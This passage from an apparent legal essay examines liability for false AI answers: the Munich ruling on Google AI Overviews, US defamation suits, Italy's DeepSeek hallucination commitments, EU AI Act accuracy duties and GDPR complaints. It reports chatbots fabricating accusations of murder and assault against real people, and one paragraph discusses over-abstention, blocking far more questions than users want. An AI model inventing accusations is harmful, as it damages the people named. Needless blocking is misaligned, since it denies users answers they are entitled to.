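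German courts treat an ordinary search engine more leniently. It usually has to act only after someone reports an obvious violation, because nobody could check every page on the web and the internet would be hard to use without search. The Munich court held that neither reason applies to AI Overviews. People can find information using the links alone, and Google can compare an overview with the pages it is based on. A groundedness checker makes this comparison and could have caught the invented connection.

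Google argued at the hearing that users can follow the links and that they know not to trust AI blindly. The court held that a speaker remains liable for a false statement even if the reader could have disproved it. It compared the overviews to newspaper front pages, which have to be acceptable on their own because many people read no further. It added that the overviews would be much less useful if users had to check every link.

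The overviews were labelled as AI-generated, but the court found nothing in their text to suggest that they might be unreliable. The judgment therefore doesn't settle what would happen if Google put a prominent warning above each overview. Such a warning would probably not have changed the result, since the court's main objection was that users' ability to check a false statement doesn't excuse it.

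The court can fine Google up to 250,000 euros each time it repeats one of the prohibited claims. The court did not award damages, and it rejected part of the publishers' request, including a ban on saying that they worked with a debt collection company. The publishers had not shown that this claim was untrue, and the court did not consider it damaging enough to make Google prove it.

By then, Google's new overviews explicitly told readers not to confuse the publisher with a dubious company. The court still issued the order, because the old claims might return and Google had not given a binding promise, backed by a penalty, to prevent this. A company that changes an answer without giving such a promise may therefore still face a court order in Germany.

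The order is an interim injunction, which a court can grant on less evidence than a final judgment requires. Google said on 12 June that it planned to appeal, according to Utah Independent's *German court holds Google responsible for AI search errors*. The Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, may address the wider issue in another case. Vetrugno's *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* reports that in May 2026 a higher court in Hamm based a similar duty on unfair competition law and allowed an appeal.

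Vetrugno sees German courts converging on liability and also cites rulings from Frankfurt and Hamburg. The Frankfurt ruling is weaker support than the others, because the court accepted liability only in principle and dismissed the claim after finding that the overview was not false.

### Why the two results differ

The cases differed in almost every respect that matters for a warning:

| | Georgia | Munich |
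|---|---|---|
| Who read the claim | one journalist, who doubted it | potentially anyone who searched for the publisher |
| Warnings | several, some about that answer | an AI label, but no warning of errors in the text |
| Claimant has to prove fault | yes | no |
| What the claimant wanted | damages | an order to stop |

Neither Walters nor the publishers were using the AI. A notice can tell a user to check an answer, but the person the answer describes may never see either one. The notice protects that person only if readers take it seriously, and they often don't, as Nahar and colleagues found with subtle fabrications. The Georgia court could avoid this problem because the answer had only one reader, who had testified about what he believed.

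Two other American cases concern readers who allegedly did believe false answers. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, says that customers cancelled contracts after an AI Overview falsely reported that the state's attorney general had sued it. The company claims damages of $110 million to $210 million. The activist Robby Starbuck says that Google's chatbots invented sexual assault accusations against him, and that a mothers' group considering whether to support his business relied on the false answers.

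In *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), a Delaware Superior Court judge refused on 24 July to dismiss the case. Google had argued that its tools warned users about possible inaccuracies and that Starbuck had not identified anyone who relied on the answers. Claims Journal (2026) reports that the judge described the case as "a new frontier for defamation law". Starbuck still has to prove his claims.

English law might produce the same result as Georgia law on the same facts, but for a different reason. Tedone notes that a claimant in England has to show serious harm to their reputation, which is difficult if the only reader didn't believe the statement. She also expects disclaimers to become less persuasive as people trust AI more. That seems right, and it would mean that the same notice gives a developer less legal protection as its model becomes more accurate.

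Warnings can also be at issue when the user is the person harmed. Schrager's *Business owner sues OpenAI over ChatGPT's allegedly faulty legal guidance* reports one such case. A commentator quoted there expects the court to weigh the alleged defect against what a fix would do to the product, and to ask whether a blanket warning was sufficient. In such a case, the developer could at least argue that the injured person had seen the warning.

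### Italy's case against DeepSeek

Regulators can object to a notice before anyone proves that a particular answer caused harm. In April 2025, Italy's competition and consumer authority (AGCM) opened a case against the Chinese developer DeepSeek for not telling users clearly enough about hallucinations. The decision (AGCM, 2025) describes a notice below the chat box that read "Generated by AI, for reference only", which appeared in English even when the user wrote in Italian.

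DeepSeek replied that users already had enough information and that no developer had found a way to eliminate hallucinations. It nevertheless offered several changes:

- a permanent notice in Italian below the chat box, telling users always to check answers because they may contain inaccuracies
- a similar notice on the registration page
- an additional notice within answers on sensitive subjects such as medicine, law and finance
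- an Italian translation of its terms of use, which explain hallucinations in more detail
- work to reduce hallucinations, through cleaner training data, further training on specialised questions and answers, and retrieval of current information from authoritative sources

The authority made these commitments binding on 16 December 2025 and closed the case without finding a violation. DeepSeek had 90 days to carry them out and 120 days to report that it had. If it breaks them, the authority can fine it between €10,000 and €10 million. PPC Land's *Italy forces DeepSeek, Mistral and Nova AI to warn users about hallucinations* (2026) reports that the authority announced the outcome on 30 April 2026, together with similar commitments from the French developer Mistral and the operator of the chatbot Nova AI.

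The new notice is better than the old one. "For reference only" doesn't tell users that an answer may be false, and a notice in a language they can't read doesn't warn them. But the authority judged the new notice effective based on its wording, language, appearance and link to the terms, and the decision doesn't mention any test of whether Italian users check more answers after seeing it.

DeepSeek's commitment to reduce the average number of hallucinations is even harder to assess, because the decision sets no starting rate, target or test. DeepSeek could report an improvement by choosing easier questions. The authority welcomed the technical work but considered the better notices sufficient on their own, so a company facing a similar complaint has little reason to offer a measurable reduction.

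Italy's communications regulator disputed the competition authority's jurisdiction. It argued that DeepSeek works like a search engine and falls under the EU's Digital Services Act, which the communications regulator enforces in Italy. The competition authority disagreed, partly because DeepSeek searches the web only if the user switches search on, and otherwise answers from what it learned in training. The communications regulator reserved the right to act separately, so DeepSeek may still face further action despite the commitments.

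### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act goes further than the Italian commitments, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems for screening job applicants, assessing people's creditworthiness, marking exams, and helping judges research the facts and the law. Article 15 requires such systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy. Their developers must state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and which metrics they used to measure this. Under Article 13, the instructions must also describe known or foreseeable circumstances that could make the system less accurate.

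A standing notice can't meet these requirements, because a developer has to test a system before declaring how accurate it is. But the instructions go to the organisation that uses the system, such as an employer or a court, and not necessarily to the people it affects, so a job applicant may never see the declared figure.

Under the EU AI Act, ordinary chatbots are not high-risk just because people ask them about medicine or law. The Act requires developers to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, but people can know this without knowing how often it is wrong. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them for systemic risks, which is different from publishing a hallucination rate for users.

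The Act also doesn't prescribe one formula for accuracy. A developer could therefore choose the denominator that makes its figure look best.

The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for most duties for high-risk AI systems, and August 2027 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, because the technical standards were not ready.

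The Munich court did not apply the AI Act to the publishers' claim. It held that the parts of the Act already in force only let them complain to a regulator, and that this did not replace any rights they had under other laws. A developer that complies with the Act can therefore still lose a defamation case.

### Notices in US state law

Some US states require notices about AI, but a notice that AI produced a text is different from a warning that the text may be wrong. California's AB 3030, in force since January 2025, requires health providers to tell patients when generative AI wrote a message about clinical matters and to explain how to reach a human, unless a licensed professional has reviewed the message. It does not require a warning that the message may be wrong.

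New York's bill S934, introduced in 2025, is of the second kind. It would require generative AI systems to display a conspicuous notice that their outputs may be inaccurate. ChatGPT and its main competitors already display a similar notice, so the rule would mostly affect smaller products without one. The bill would not require companies to find out how often their systems are wrong.

The California law gives providers a better incentive, because they can avoid the notice by having a professional check the message. A law on inaccurate outputs could work the same way, for instance by allowing a shorter notice for a system that had passed an independent test on the relevant subject.

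### False personal data

People can also challenge a false answer under European data protection law. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and to take every reasonable step to correct or delete inaccurate data. It protects only individuals, so the Munich court did not apply it to the two publishing companies.

The Austrian privacy group noyb has filed two complaints against OpenAI on this basis. The first, in April 2024, was about a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI said it could not correct the date and could only block answers about the person, which would also have removed accurate information, as ChatGPT's name filter did.

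The second complaint, which noyb filed in Norway in March 2025, was much more serious. ChatGPT had told Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no criminal record, that he had murdered two of his sons. The answer mixed this with true details, including his home town and the number of his children. noyb argued that a company can't meet its duty to keep data accurate by publishing false information about people and adding a small disclaimer that it may not be true.

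This argument is persuasive when the false statement is an accusation of murder. The GDPR's accuracy rule protects the person described, and a warning to readers does little for that person. But the rule requires only "every reasonable step", which gives developers a defence. Nobody can list every false statement a model might make about every person, so a strict duty to prevent them all would in practice require chatbots to stop discussing private individuals. A narrower duty to respond once someone reports a false statement would be much easier to meet.

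### Whether the rules reward testing

The rules give developers very different reasons to test. A developer can satisfy a notice law just by giving the notice, and nearly the same is true under the Italian decision. Measurement helps a developer comply with the AI Act, but the Act covers few chatbots. Under the Georgia judgment, trying to reduce errors counts in a developer's favour, whether or not it publishes the results.

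In the Munich case, the publishers didn't have to prove fault, so Google could not have won by showing that its overviews were accurate 99.9% of the time. Testing would have helped only if it had led Google to fix or withhold the false answer. The judgment also puts pressure on developers to check more than whether an answer matches its sources. Google had pointed to negative customer reviews, but the court held that anonymous reviews were not enough to establish damaging factual claims, and noted that Google had not shown that it had checked them at all.

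Liability of this kind can also encourage over-abstention. A company may have to pay for a false accusation but usually pays nothing for withholding a true answer, so it may block far more questions about people and businesses than users would want.

Developers may worry that a claimant will use their test results against them. The Georgia judgment should reduce this worry about general error rates. Knowing that its model gets 5% of claims wrong doesn't show that a company knew a particular statement about Walters was false. The court rejected the idea that knowing a model can make mistakes is enough to establish negligence, let alone actual malice.

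A record of a specific false statement creates more legal risk for a company. Starbuck says he told Google about the false accusations several times over two years. Quinn Emanuel notes that courts normally judge fault at the time of publication, so a later complaint can't show what the company knew earlier. But a chatbot can repeat the accusation after the company has received the complaint. OpenAI's tests on flagged conversations raise the same issue. If one of those conversations contained a false accusation against a named person, and a new model repeated it in testing, releasing the model without a fix would be hard to defend.

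Test results could also show that a company had a way to reduce wrong answers and chose not to use it. Suppose its tests found that a check removed two thirds of wrong answers, but the company left the check out because it would have lowered accuracy. A claimant could argue that this was negligent. The company could reply that the check would also have withheld many correct answers, and it would need the same test results to prove this.

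A company can reduce this risk more safely by recording what it did about each serious finding, and why, than by avoiding tests. Quinn Emanuel similarly advises AI companies to set up a procedure for complaints, because "ignoring notice is a bad fact". Avoiding tests would deprive the company of the kind of evidence that helped OpenAI in Georgia, and it would not stop people from reporting false answers.

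Internal records would also be better evidence than a chatbot's own account of its developer. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) discusses Starbuck's attempt to prove actual malice using a chatbot that allegedly incriminated Google. A chatbot can fabricate claims about its developer just as it can fabricate a criminal record, so a court should check the company's emails and test logs before believing such claims.
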